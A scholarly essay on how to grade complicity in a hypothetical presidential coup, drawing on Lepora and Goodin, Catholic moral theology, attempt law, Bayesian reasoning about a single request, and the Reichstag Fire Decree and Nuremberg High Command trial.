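Catholic theologians were sorting helpers by closeness centuries before Lepora and Goodin. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned a proposition about a servant who lends his shoulders, carries a ladder or opens a gate for a master who wants to climb through a window to "violate a virgin". According to the proposition, the servant does not sin mortally if he fears that his master will otherwise mistreat him, glare at him or throw him out of the house. Flannery's *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (2021) describes how this case fits with the theory of Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian priest whose manual of moral theology became the main authority on cooperation with evil. Barrera notes that Christian ethicists still start from Liguori's principle when they assess people who inadvertently make others' wrongdoing easier.

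Liguori held that formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad will, is always a sin. Material cooperation, in which the helper contributes to the bad action without intending it, is permissible if the helper's act is good or indifferent in itself and the helper has a good enough reason. The reason has to be stronger if the sin is graver or if the help comes closer to carrying it out.

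Later manuals divided material cooperation further, as the theologian Germain Grisez explains in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*. Immediate cooperation is part of carrying out the wrong, while mediate cooperation is separate from it and is proximate or remote depending on how directly it contributes. An officer who hates the coup but locks the chamber for fear of dismissal gives immediate cooperation. An aide who takes the list to the police gives proximate mediate cooperation, and the caterer's cooperation is remote.

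Much of this agrees with Lepora and Goodin. Their co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong, include the people whom the manuals called immediate cooperators. Many manuals also recognised "necessary" cooperation, without which the wrongdoer could not proceed, and this is close to an essential contribution. Both accounts treat the helper's intentions separately from the closeness of the help. But Liguori absolutely forbids formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin blame the helper more for sharing that purpose, but still allow that the act might be right on balance.

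The older theory had trouble with the servant's ladder. Liguori called holding a ladder for a thief "truly indifferent" because people hold ladders for good and bad purposes, but it is hard to see why the servant's case is different. Flannery argues that a helper can cooperate formally without sharing the wrongdoer's intention, if the help makes sense only as part of what the wrongdoer is doing. He contrasts a reluctant medical student who hands instruments to an abortionist with a receptionist who keeps people out of the operating room during every procedure. Grisez reads Liguori more narrowly and counts help as formal only if the helper shares some of the bad intention. An aide who delivers the arrest list while hoping the police will ignore it would probably be a formal cooperator for Flannery and a material one for Grisez.

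A helper can also cooperate formally with a stage before the main wrong. *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?* (Watt, 2021) includes cases where the helper intends someone else's wrongful preparation for a further wrong. An example would be a lawyer who wants the president to have a decree ready as a threat but hopes it will never be signed.

The manuals differ on where proximate cooperation ends and remote cooperation begins. Multiplying the chances avoids the need for a line, but someone then has to estimate them. Grisez thinks closeness doesn't matter in itself but tends to accompany things that do, such as the effect on the helper's own character and on people who follow the helper's example. He gives the example of a secretary who types letters she knows contain lies. Her participation in the lying is immediate, but she may have a good enough reason to keep the job. He also points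 out that Jesus's participation in a grave injustice was immediate when he carried his own cross.

I think the secretary example shows only that proximity is not enough for serious blame. If her employer could have typed the letters himself, her work scores high on proximity but low on centrality, and the low centrality explains why her part seems small.

### Preparation and attempt

Criminal courts have had to decide how close to committing a crime someone must come before it counts as an attempt, because the law generally punishes attempts but not mere preparation. If investigators find the finished decree unsigned in the president's desk, whether the president has attempted a coup depends on which test the court uses. The lawyer's liability as an accomplice would usually depend on the answer too, although prosecutors might be able to charge both with conspiracy instead.

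According to a criminal law treatise (*§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*), some courts used to find an attempt only after the last act, when the person had done everything they thought necessary to commit the crime. An unsigned decree would fall well short of this, since the president would still have to sign it and give the orders.

Other courts ask whether the plan has come dangerously close to success. A Rhode Island judgment, *State v. Latraverse*, quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo on this test. Holmes wrote in a 1901 arson case that the difference between preparation and attempt was "a question of degree", and held that an attempt could be complete even though the accused still had a chance to change his mind. Cardozo wrote in 1925 that the acts must bring the project "within dangerous proximity" to the crime. By this standard, a decree in a desk drawer is probably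 still preparation, but it may be part of an attempt once the president has a pen in hand and troops are waiting outside the chamber. The treatise adds that courts may draw the line earlier when the crime is more serious or the evidence of intent is clearer, and both considerations could count against a president planning a coup.

The third test comes from Section 5.01 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute wrote for states to adopt. It requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, another part of the same treatise, this shifts the focus from what remains to be done to what the person has already done. The decree could well qualify if the president ordered it for the plan and it names a date for suspending the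 legislature. A general template for emergencies probably wouldn't. People accused of plotting a coup are likely to say they were only preparing, as some did in Brazil.

Of these tests, dangerous proximity is the closest to Lepora and Goodin's idea. The substantial step test can give quite different results. Suppose two presidents have identical decrees in their desks, but one's army is 95% likely to accept the decree and the other's is 10% likely to. Both presidents may have taken the same substantial step, but with the other chances unchanged, the proximity of the first president's lawyer is 0.73 and that of the second's is 0.08. A court also has to decide whether there was an attempt, whereas someone grading the lawyer can settle on 0.6 without deciding when the preparation ended.

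### What can be undone

Some early acts are hard to undo. Lepora and Goodin point out that an irreversible act can lock in the acts that follow it, and so strongly influence the wrong without being close to it.

The Rwandan refugee camps show that even an early decision can be hard to undo. The organisations that set up the camps did not separate the militias from the civilians. Many people's choices lay between that decision and the abuses that followed, but once the militias had settled in, separating them was practically impossible. Everyone who entered the camps also automatically received refugee status, and with it a protection against being sent home that, according to Lepora and Goodin, nobody could revoke. Their book *On Complicity and Compromise* treats the original set-up as definitely essential to the militias' use of the refugees as human shields. Later decisions made the problem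 worse. When security deteriorated, the UN refugee agency hired 300 people with powers of arrest and let the camp leadership choose them.

Suppose an official helps the president replace the constitutional court's judges a year before a coup. If five doubtful choices remain, each with a 0.8 chance of going the president's way, the act's proximity is only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. But if the new judges have long terms and are hard to remove, its irreversibility might be 0.9.

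Measuring both proximity and irreversibility risks counting the same effect twice. If the new judges make the army more likely to accept the decree, this already raises the official's proximity, because each probability in the product takes earlier events into account. Irreversibility should cover only what would remain if someone tried to stop the plan and repair the damage. Lepora and Goodin warn that the aspects of a contribution may interact.

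The scale runs from 0, for something anyone could undo immediately, to 1, for something nobody could ever undo. For the three running examples, 0.5 for the decree, 0.8 for the list and 0.1 for the formatting seem reasonable, though someone who knew the country well might change these judgments.

The decree gets 0.5 because others can cancel it, but not always quickly. South Korea's president declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and lifted it about six hours later, after the National Assembly voted against it. India's Emergency lasted 21 months. Even when a government cancels a decree, people imprisoned under it don't get that time back.

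The list gets 0.8 because the police can copy it as soon as they have it, and deleting the original then achieves nothing. They may act on it within hours, before anyone can correct a mistake, and some of the people they arrest may not survive. The score is below 1 because addresses go out of date and officials can move if warned.

The press officer's formatting gets 0.1. Removing the letterhead would leave the planners with the text they started with, and the president's office can withdraw the release. The office can't make readers forget the release, but they will mostly remember its words, which the press officer didn't write.

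### Help after the seizure

A president who has suspended the legislature still has to keep the chamber closed, the opposition's leaders in prison and the civil service at work. Help that arrives after the first arrests may still cause later ones. Lepora and Goodin argue that condoning a wrong today can likewise help to sustain the practice and so contribute to what the wrongdoers do tomorrow. Their examples of condoning include the US ambassador's call, after the Rwandan genocide, for the new government to share power with the exiled leaders of the forces that had carried it out.

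The simplest way to grade help given after the seizure is to treat the continued hold on power as the wrong and multiply the chances of the steps that remain after the new task. Suppose the decree expires after thirty days, and the ministry asks a different lawyer to draft an extension. If there is a 0.95 chance that the president will sign it and a 0.9 chance that officials will keep obeying, this lawyer's proximity is about 0.86, higher than the original lawyer's 0.6, even though the second lawyer had nothing to do with the coup. If the government would have to release its prisoners without an extension, the second lawyer's centrality may also be high.

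Silence can help in the same way. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* notes that failing to report a crime contributes to the next one if the criminals commit it because they know nobody will report them. An official who discovers the arrest list the next morning and keeps quiet may be contributing to a second round of arrests. If the president has already fled and the prisoners are free, silence contributes nothing to the seizure, though it may obstruct the inquiry.

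### The planner who is far away

The obvious objection to proximity is that a planner can be further from the seizure than anyone else. An adviser might design the coup in March, leave the country in April and play no part in the arrests in June, with a dozen people still having to make their own choices in between. If distance reduces blame, the adviser seems less blameworthy than the press officer, which can't be right. Thomas Aquinas put the more distant person first. As Flannery notes, he held that whoever orders a harm owes restitution before the person who carries it out.

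Lepora and Goodin can agree with Aquinas, because they grade a person's role in the planning separately from proximity. An adviser may score low on proximity and high on planning. The adviser may also be more than a contributor. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of someone who helps plan a bank robbery and then backs out. That person is a co-principal in the conspiracy and a complicit contributor to the robbery that the others carry out.

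This reply doesn't cover a remote helper who planned nothing. Suppose a technician spends a year building a system that lets the president's office cut off every phone in the capital, and knows what it is for. If the planners are certain to go through with the coup, the chances of the remaining steps multiply to nearly 1, and the technician deserves no less blame for acting early. If the coup is in real doubt, the technician has taken a smaller risk with other people's freedom, and less blame seems fair. On this view, the number of people between the technician and the coup doesn't matter morally in itself, as Blomberg and Grisez would also lead one to expect.

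Even a fair discount can be abused. The lawyer may draft the decree expecting the cabinet to reject it, the ministers may let it through expecting the army to refuse, and the generals may obey because they expect a court to step in. Each can then believe that their part was unlikely to matter. Estimates of the chances, such as the 0.8 for the cabinet and the army, should already account for ministers who would like to stop the coup but hope a general will do it for them.

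## Judging what the helper knows and whether it shares the aim

Two researchers could give the president's office identical lists of opposition officials. One might believe the office wants to send invitations to a reception, while the other knows the police are waiting for the list. Their work scores the same for centrality, proximity and irreversibility, but only the second researcher has knowingly helped with a coup.

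### What makes a helper responsible

Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions in *Responsibility for Complicity*, the fifth chapter of their book. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. The helper must know that the work contributes to someone else's action, and must also know that the action is wrong. A helper who could and should have known either of these things counts as knowing it.

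The next chapter, *Assessing Acts of Complicity*, explains that the helper bears no blame for complicity if any of these conditions fails completely. A researcher who leaves a list on a train, where a plotter finds it, has contributed only by accident. If the researcher has good reason to believe the story about the reception, they don't know what the list contributes to. The condition about wrongness can fail even when the helper knows the whole plan. Suppose the president's staff show the ministry lawyer forged evidence that the legislature's leaders are about to let in a foreign army. The lawyer knows exactly what the decree will do, but thinks it is lawful self-defence.

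Whether the forgery excuses the lawyer depends on what "could and should have known" means. For Lepora and Goodin, "could" covers whatever the helper had some way of finding out, and "should" covers the part of that which was worth the time and effort to find out. If the forgery would have fooled anyone, the lawyer is not to blame. But if the constitution never allows a president to suspend the legislature, the lawyer should have looked that up. Philosophers still disagree about whether blame requires actual awareness of doing wrong or only what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls the mere capacity for awareness. "Should have known" is closer to the second view.

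Voluntariness can be partial. The bank teller at gunpoint has no real choice, but *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* also mentions an engineer whose employer threatens to fire her unless she helps build an oppressive system. Losing her job would be serious, but she can still refuse, so the threat reduces her blame without removing it.

None of the three conditions requires the helper to want the wrong to happen. Lepora and Goodin imagine a wife who drugs her husband so she can spend time with her lover. A doctor who knows this prescribes the drugs for a large fee, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. The doctor is still complicit, and so is a lawyer who drafts the decree only to keep earning a salary.

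Criminal courts have not always agreed on whether knowingly helping a crime is enough to make someone an accomplice. According to Kutz's *Causeless complicity* (2007), knowledge was enough in Britain at the time, while the dominant American rule required a purpose of helping. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1938 that an accomplice must take part in the venture "as something he wishes to bring about". The salaried lawyer could have used that as a legal defence, but it is a poor moral one, because people are in prison partly through work that the lawyer knew would help to put them there.

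### Following a plan and wanting it to work

Once a helper meets the minimum conditions, other facts about their state of mind can raise the grade. In the fourth chapter, *Grading Engagement with Wrongdoing*, Lepora and Goodin distinguish plan-makers from plan-takers. A scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job on it purely for pay and to someone else's specification are both complicit, but only the first is a plan-maker.

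Some plan-takers adopt the plan as their own, watch what the others are doing and adjust their work so that the whole plan succeeds. Others merely accept the plan and do exactly what it specifies, sometimes even when they can see that it will fail. Lepora and Goodin call this difference responsiveness, and they count it, along with the planning role, towards the size of the contribution.

Suppose the announcement tells people to be indoors by nine, but the decree sets the curfew at eight. One press officer formats the text as it stands. Another notices the mismatch, calls the ministry and corrects it. The second helped the planners more, so the higher grade is fair. But the correction doesn't show that this press officer wants the coup to succeed, because good press officers correct mistakes in everything they handle, including announcements they dislike. Help is better evidence of a shared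 aim when it goes beyond the job, as when a press officer suggests that the release go out before the opposition can hold a press conference.

How far a helper shares the planners' purpose depends on how much their aims overlap, how strongly the helper holds the shared aims, and how far those aims guide what the helper does. A researcher who wants the opposition's leaders off television, but not in prison, shares part of the purpose. A press officer may be a devoted supporter of the president and yet format the release only because it is next in the queue. The officer shares many of the planners' aims, but those aims hardly guide the work. Lepora and Goodin recognise that when someone has several reasons for doing a task, and shares only one of them with the wrongdoers, it may be unclear whether that reason moved them. To help decide, one can ask whether the press officer would have stayed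 until midnight to format a release about road repairs.

Lepora and Goodin add shared purpose to a helper's total blame separately from contribution, so it can raise the total even when the helper contributed very little.

### Taking part without making a difference

In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz gives the helper's intention a larger role. He starts from the worst harms of modern life, which large groups usually cause. If people are responsible only for the difference they make individually, and no individual makes a difference, nobody is responsible for the harm.

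Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make". Pauer-Studer (2018) quotes and criticises the principle in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. To take part, a person needs a "participatory intention", an intention to do one's own part in something the group is doing. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, each has contributed only a purchase, but each can truthfully say "we had a picnic". Kutz thinks people can commit a wrong together in the same way.

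Christopher Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden. He answers the pilots' excuse, that their own plane changed nothing, by pointing to what the crews intended. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave, concludes that nobody should accuse an individual crewman of homicide, but that each owes regret, remembrance and an honest look at what he took part in. A crewman who used that excuse to dismiss his part would be missing something important.

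A press officer might want the president to rule without a legislature, and format the release as a contribution to that goal. The formatting has a centrality of 0, but on Kutz's view the press officer is still accountable for the locked chamber and the arrests, not just the formatting. Kutz defends a similar position in criminal law with a New Zealand case. A man named Larkin overheard some people talking about robbing a liquor store and stood watch outside without telling them. The appeal court decided that he had arrived too late to be an accomplice. Kutz argues that if Larkin had been there in time, he would have been one, even though the burglars neither knew about his help nor needed it.

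Kutz's principle is harder to apply to a press officer who says, "I only do the layout." Kutz discusses Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings who says she only works in the lab, although her university laboratory develops technology with military money, probably for weapons. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not sincerely keep the two apart in her own mind. Pauer-Studer objects that some people are good at keeping such things apart, and that their talent for self-deception shouldn't excuse them. She would ask whether the person's description of the job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution they work for. A basketball player can commit a foul and remain a player, but one who rejects the rules altogether is no longer playing basketball. Likewise, "I keep the public informed" is a fair description of a press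 officer's job when the office announces lawful decisions, but not when it is announcing the end of the legislature. Pauer-Studer's test works well for permanent staff but is less useful for a freelance designer who receives a single document and has no role in the office.

Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz blurs the difference between participating and contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. A press officer who knows about the coup but doesn't care whether it succeeds may likewise have contributed without participating. Kutz treats such help separately, in a later chapter of his book. For grading single tasks, Lepora and Goodin's conditions are a better starting point, because most people who do office work for a coup will not think of themselves as part of it. Kutz's principle is most useful for judging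 an enthusiast whose help the planners didn't need.

### What a helper is to blame for, and how much

Holding that enthusiast accountable for the whole coup may still seem excessive. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan (2021) use the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between the scope of blame, which is what someone is to blame for, and its degree, which is how much they are to blame for it. Kutz accepts that members of a group can be accountable to different degrees, but Collins and de Haan think he often makes the scope too wide.

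They argue that a person's scope can cover their own contribution only, some of what others did as well, or everything the group did. Three things widen it:

- **Shared intention.** The members' plans depend on one another and fit together. Two people who merely hope for the same result share much less.
- **Influence.** A person who persuades someone else to act is partly to blame for what that person does. So is someone who could reasonably have talked them out of it and didn't try.
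- **Common knowledge.** Each person knows what the others intend, and knows that the others know it too.

Kutz's principle gives the same scope to a looter who slips into a shop that others have broken open and to one who runs ahead shouting that the street is ripe for looting. Collins and de Haan give the second looter a wider scope because that looter influenced the rest. They also describe three siblings who set out to protect a younger one from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, and the eldest beats the bully up. Kutz would put the beating within all three siblings' scope. Collins and de Haan think this makes the other two's scope depend too much on luck, since they had no idea the beating would happen.

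The president and the minister, who planned the coup in person and encouraged each other to go through with it, are each to blame for nearly all of it. The willing press officer, who has never met the plotters and has persuaded nobody, is to blame for the formatting and perhaps a little more. If the press officer had sat in on the planning and urged a wavering minister to sign the arrest orders, the press officer would be to blame for the signature too.

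A narrow scope doesn't guarantee a low degree. Collins and de Haan suggest that the harm the group does sets a range of blame, and that a person's own conduct and state of mind determine where they fall within it. Using figures they admit are invented, they give people who steal a wallet together between 1 and 20 units of blame, and people who contribute to a genocide between 2,000 and 3,000. On these figures, even the most willing wallet thief is less to blame than the most reluctant blameworthy contributor to genocide. This fits Lepora and Goodin's view that the badness of the wrong affects every helper's grade.

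Organisations that do harm often keep their junior staff ignorant of it, and Collins and de Haan accept the uncomfortable result that this narrows the scope of the staff's blame. A president could keep helpers ignorant in the same way by giving each of them only one piece of the work. Narrower blame seems right for helpers who had no reason to suspect anything. For the others, blame depends a lot on what they could have worked out from their piece.

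### Seeing one request and not the plan

A helper seldom sees the plan. The researcher gets a message asking for a list of opposition officials, with a deadline and perhaps a reason. An AI model is usually in the same position, and Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on new evidence, shows how much one message should change an estimate of the sender's aim. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests for such a list serves a seizure of power. Out of a million requests, 100 come from plotters and 999,900 from journalists, lobbyists, students and other honest people. This message asks for home addresses as well as names. If half of plotters' requests do that, but only 1 in 1,000 honest requests does, a plotter's request is 500 times as likely to ask for addresses. In the million requests, 50 from plotters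 and about 1,000 from honest people ask for them, so the probability that this message serves a seizure is 50 out of 1,050, or about 4.8%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by 500 gives about 0.05 to 1, which is again a probability of 4.8%.

A plotter is 500 times more likely than an honest requester to use this wording, so seeing it raises the risk of a plot almost 500-fold. Plots are so rare, however, that about 20 in 21 of these requests are still honest. Researchers may treat the wording as proof if they overlook how rare plots are, or ignore the increased risk if they consider only that rarity.

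The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. If 1 request in 1,000 served a seizure, the same wording would raise the probability to 33%. If only 1 in a million did, the wording would raise it to just 0.05%. The starting figure should reflect where and when the request is made. For a researcher on the staff of a president whose election a court has just annulled, 1 in 10,000 is probably much too low.

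The estimate should move most when a request includes details that its innocent purpose doesn't require. A lobbyist needs names, posts and office telephone numbers, but has little use for the name of the school that an official's children attend. Timing can matter too. Many people want a list of legislators before an important vote, but few need to know where each of them will sleep the night before. Ordinary confidentiality is weak evidence, since governments also keep budgets and appointments secret until they announce them. It is more suspicious if an aide asks the researcher to hide the work from the ministry's own lawyers, or gives two colleagues different reasons for it.

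If the aide also insists on a kind of secrecy that is 20 times more likely in a plot, the odds rise from 0.05 to about 1, and the probability to 50%. This calculation holds only if the two clues are independent. If people who want home addresses usually ask for secrecy, whatever their reasons, the secrecy might be only twice as likely in a plot, and the probability would be about 9%.

The requester's political party should not affect the estimate. Hardly any members of any party are planning a coup, and members of all parties have honest reasons to want lists. A researcher who treats party as evidence will probably be measuring their own dislikes, and may overlook a plotter from the party they support. The requester's job should affect the estimate, because a president's chief of staff may be able to arrange arrests and a student can't. An assurance that the list is for lawful purposes is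 very weak evidence, because a plotter would readily give the same assurance.

Nor does the badness of a coup make one any likelier. It does lower the probability at which a helper should start checking.

### When to ask, and when not asking is a fault

If 4.8% of such requests come from plotters, refusing them all would turn away about 20 honest people for each plotter. But asking what the list is for takes a minute, and people could go to prison if the researcher doesn't ask. By Lepora and Goodin's standard, the researcher clearly ought to ask.

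The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) covers clients who may want a lawyer's help with a crime or fraud outside litigation. It rejects a blanket duty to investigate every client and holds that clients are generally entitled to be believed. But a lawyer who knows facts that make a crime or fraud highly probable must inquire. Other professional duties, such as competence, can require questions when the probability is lower, depending partly on how likely and how serious the harm is. The opinion cites an Indiana ethics opinion about a woman who wanted a document giving her sole power over her wealthy grandfather's affairs. The lawyer had not spoken to the grandfather, and a paralegal had seen that his condition had deteriorated. The woman might have been telling the truth, but the lawyer should have found out before drafting anything.

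Asking for a reason helps only to the extent that honest requesters and plotters would answer differently. Suppose 90% of honest requesters and 60% of plotters would give the researcher a plausible reason. A plausible reason then lowers the probability that the requester is a plotter only from 4.8% to about 3.2%, while failure to give one raises it to about 17%. The researcher can learn more by offering a list without home addresses and seeing whether the requester still wants it.

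The American Bar Association tells lawyers that they should usually decline the work or withdraw if a client won't provide what they need to judge whether it is legal. But after a reasonable inquiry, they can ordinarily believe an otherwise trustworthy client even if some doubt remains, and their decision should not be judged in hindsight.

Not asking is worst when the helper suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that this "willful blindness" requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in the case had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning that the product was a copy. The court could see no reason for this silence except to let the company deny knowledge later.

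A researcher who puts the chance of a plot at 4.8% and just continues with the list does not meet this test, but may be reckless, which means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. A researcher who thinks a plot is 80% likely and tells the aide "don't tell me what it's for" does meet it. This second researcher might object that the aide would only have lied. The objection would be stronger from someone who suspected nothing and had no other way to find out, but it is weak here because the researcher already thought a plot was likely and could have refused without asking.

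Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and may not always be as blameworthy. He suggested that the blame might depend on why the person stayed blind, which is plausible in a coup. A junior clerk may keep quiet because people who ask questions in that office get arrested, while a senior official may keep quiet so that he can later tell an inquiry he didn't know. The clerk's fear is a reason for leniency because it makes the silence less voluntary, but the official's wish for an alibi is not.

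## Drafting the emergency decree

A lawyer who drafts an emergency decree usually learns more about the plan than a researcher who compiles a list, because the decree contains much of the plan. Somebody has to tell the lawyer which body will close, which rights will lapse and when, so the lawyer is unlikely to be unaware of what is planned.

### What the decree does

To close the legislature, the president needs help from soldiers, police and officials who were following its laws the day before. The decree gives them a legal reason to obey. In the *High Command Trial* (1948), an American case against senior German officers, the US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that a field commander may presume an order is lawful unless it is criminal on its face or the commander knows it is criminal. A decree that cites the right article of the constitution makes it easier to presume this. It also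 gives a police captain who makes arrests under it a defense to offer in court later.

The decree also lists the powers it suspends. Without that written list, police officers who think they need a warrant may keep asking for one. The decree's dates let people who have never met act at the same hour and know how long the new rules are supposed to last.

### The decree of 28 February 1933

The Reichstag Fire Decree shows how much a few short clauses can do. An arsonist set fire to the German parliament on the evening of 27 February 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor. *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge, 2000) reconstructs what followed. Before midnight, the Nazi leaders ordered the arrest of Communist members of parliament and party officials. A senior police official, Ludwig Grauert, then suggested an emergency decree, apparently to give the arrests a legal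 basis. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, brought a draft to the cabinet late the next morning, and President Paul von Hindenburg had signed it by evening.

The *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*, in the English text from German History in Documents and Images, has only six sections. Section 1 suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice", including those protecting personal liberty, the press and the right of assembly. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry *Reichstag Fire Decree*, this let the regime imprison opponents without a specific charge. Section 2 let the national government take over a state's powers if the state failed to restore order. Section 4 made inciting disobedience punishable by prison or a fine, and section 5 extended the death penalty to crimes such as arson and high treason.

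Sections 1 and 2 mattered most, but only section 2 was really new. Raithel and Strenge found that section 1 repeated a standard clause from a model decree that the justice ministry had written in 1919. Section 2 let the national government judge whether a state had failed. The Nazis used it, together with pressure from their paramilitaries, to remove the state governments they did not yet control.

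Copying section 1 probably took a few minutes, but the task still matters because the mass detentions that followed relied on the clause being in force in 1933, regardless of who first wrote it. The decree mattered less to the first arrests, which the police made under an earlier decree of 4 February.

The decree did not complete the seizure either, so a map of the whole seizure would also need to include the Enabling Act. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, says that the decree created a permanent state of emergency, but that the Nazis got the formal legality they wanted only when parliament passed the Enabling Act on 23 March.

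Nobody knows who drafted the decree, because the ministry's files on it have not survived. The cabinet minutes record some of the changes. Vice-Chancellor Franz von Papen had section 2 give its powers to the "Reich government" instead of the interior minister. He seems to have hoped that this would preserve some of his own influence, but it did not, and the change had little effect. The justice minister, Franz Gürtner, asked for more crimes to be added to section 5, and the final text included versions of them, which exposed more people to a possible death sentence.

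### Whether drafting is part of the seizure

Lepora and Goodin distinguish co-principals, whose acts are part of the wrong, from contributors. Most of the tasks in a coup are easy to place in one category or the other, but drafting the decree is not.

The argument for calling the drafter a co-principal is that the president's act of putting the decree into force is itself the legal suspension of the legislature, and the lawyer chose the decree's words. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm only contributes to the harm that others do with it, while consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. The decree looks more like the database than the algorithm because it is written for one president, one legislature and one date.

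On the other hand, the draft can't suspend the legislature until the president signs it. If the president died before signing, the legislature would stay open even though the lawyer had done everything asked. The consultants installed a working system, whereas the lawyer wrote a text that someone else had to put into force. And if producing the text were enough to make someone a co-principal, the typist would be one too.

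Even if the coup depended on the lawyer, the lawyer could be an accomplice rather than a principal. Gardner argues in *Complicity and causality* that both make a difference to the wrong, so making a difference can't be what distinguishes a principal.

The case against treating the drafter as a co-principal seems stronger for a ministry lawyer who writes what the president's staff have already decided than for one who decides what the decree should do. A lawyer who proposes closing the constitutional court as well as the legislature has helped make the plan and is a co-principal in at least the conspiracy.

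Calling the drafter a co-principal would make the drafting definitely essential, but that would raise its centrality only from 0.8 to 1. Even this increase is debatable, since a coup by force alone would need no decree.

### The High Command Case

In *United States v. von Leeb*, the High Command Case at Nuremberg, several staff officers argued that only the commander was responsible for orders issued in the commander's name. The tribunal rejected this. It held that ideas must become properly prepared orders before an army can act on them, and that preparing those orders is the staff officers' job. If the idea is criminal under international law, a staff officer who puts it into the form of a military order, personally or through subordinates, "commits a criminal act".

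The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949) also quotes the tribunal's answer to officers who said they had only written down what they were told. The judges reasoned that they were "not mere transcribers of orders", because some had testified that they softened their superiors' wishes in the interests of legality and humanity, and they could also use that power for other ends.

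At the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg, the prosecution wanted commanders to answer for any criminal order they transmitted in any way. The judges thought this went too far, because headquarters staff routinely relayed many orders from above, often without the commander seeing them. A field commander was guilty only if he had passed the order down the chain of command himself and either it was criminal on its face or he knew it was criminal. But a staff officer who personally acted to get a criminal order to the right units was as guilty as one who drafted it. The judges therefore distinguished between personal acts and office routine, rather than between writing an order and delivering it.

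They also excused field commanders from judging fine points of law because the commanders were "soldiers—not lawyers", an excuse that hardly applies to a lawyer who drafts a decree.

Rudolf Lehmann was a lawyer. He headed the legal department of the German armed forces' high command from 1938 and never joined the Nazi party. The judges considered his part in five orders or groups of orders:

| Order | Lehmann's part | Finding |
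| --- | --- | --- |
| Commissar Order, to kill captured Soviet political officers | An immaterial change to the wording on courts martial | No criminal connection |
| Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order, which let troops punish Soviet civilians without trial | Main factor in its final form | Guilty |
| Commando Order, to kill captured commandos | Subordinate; added nothing to its viciousness | Guilty |
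| Night and Fog Decree, against resistance in occupied countries | Major craftsman of its final form | Guilty |
| Terror and Sabotage Decrees, which ended courts martial for civilians in occupied countries | Minor | Guilty |

The Barbarossa order shows most clearly what a drafter can add. Lehmann wrote a draft in April 1941, discussed it with other officers and submitted a fourth version, which Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel signed with a few small changes. Lehmann had made the order milder in some ways, leaving out an army draft's inflammatory language and its threat against civilians who merely intended to fight as guerrillas. But he insisted that the courts should have none of the cases, although the army's General Müller wanted them to keep the doubtful ones. Lehmann feared that the courts would acquit people for lack of evidence and that Hitler would then call them too lenient. The judges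 called excluding the courts one of the most vicious parts of the order, and noted that the idea had obviously not come from Hitler or Keitel.

Lehmann received seven years in prison for all of this together, so the sentence does not show how much weight the judges gave each order. Their findings are still close to a set of grades. They did not find him guilty for making a trivial edit to a murderous order, but they did for playing a minor part in drafting one, and they condemned him most strongly for a clause that was his own idea.

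The judgment doesn't settle whether a drafter is a co-principal. The occupation law the tribunal applied also covered accessories, people who took a consenting part in the crime, and people connected with plans for it, so the judges didn't have to decide.

### The drafter's grade

The earlier estimates for the decree were 0.8 for centrality, 0.6 for proximity and 0.5 for irreversibility. They apply to a typical self-coup decree, and the decree's wording can change all three.

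The lawyer's task is far less central if the president's staff bring a finished text and ask the lawyer only to number the paragraphs. That contribution resembles Lehmann's edit to the Commissar Order.

Proximity is higher if the draft leaves fewer people able to stop the decree. A lawyer who suggests that the decree take effect on the president's signature, instead of requiring the cabinet's approval, brings the seizure closer because several ministers lose the chance to refuse.

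The 0.5 for irreversibility assumed that somebody could cancel the decree, which stopped being true in 1933. The German parliament had the right to demand the repeal of emergency decrees, but it had already been dissolved when Hindenburg signed this one. Raithel and Strenge explain that the next parliament made this right ineffective by passing the Enabling Act, which let the government make laws without parliament. The suspension of basic rights lasted until the regime fell in 1945. A decree that closes the only body able to revoke it should score above 0.5, perhaps 0.8. An expiry date lowers the score only if the president can't extend the decree alone.

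The task also gets a higher grade if the drafter responds to obstacles. For example, a lawyer might notice that a court could block the decree within two days and add a clause to prevent that.

The lawyer's responsibility will usually be high, unless a forgery or a threat excuses them. Drafting a clause that closes the legislature is a deliberate act, and a constitutional lawyer is better placed than almost anyone to know whether the president has the power to do so.

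It is harder to tell from the draft whether Lehmann shared Hitler's aims. He said he shut out the courts to protect them from Hitler's criticism. That motive may have fallen well short of sharing those aims, but the clause was just as dangerous to the civilians it exposed.

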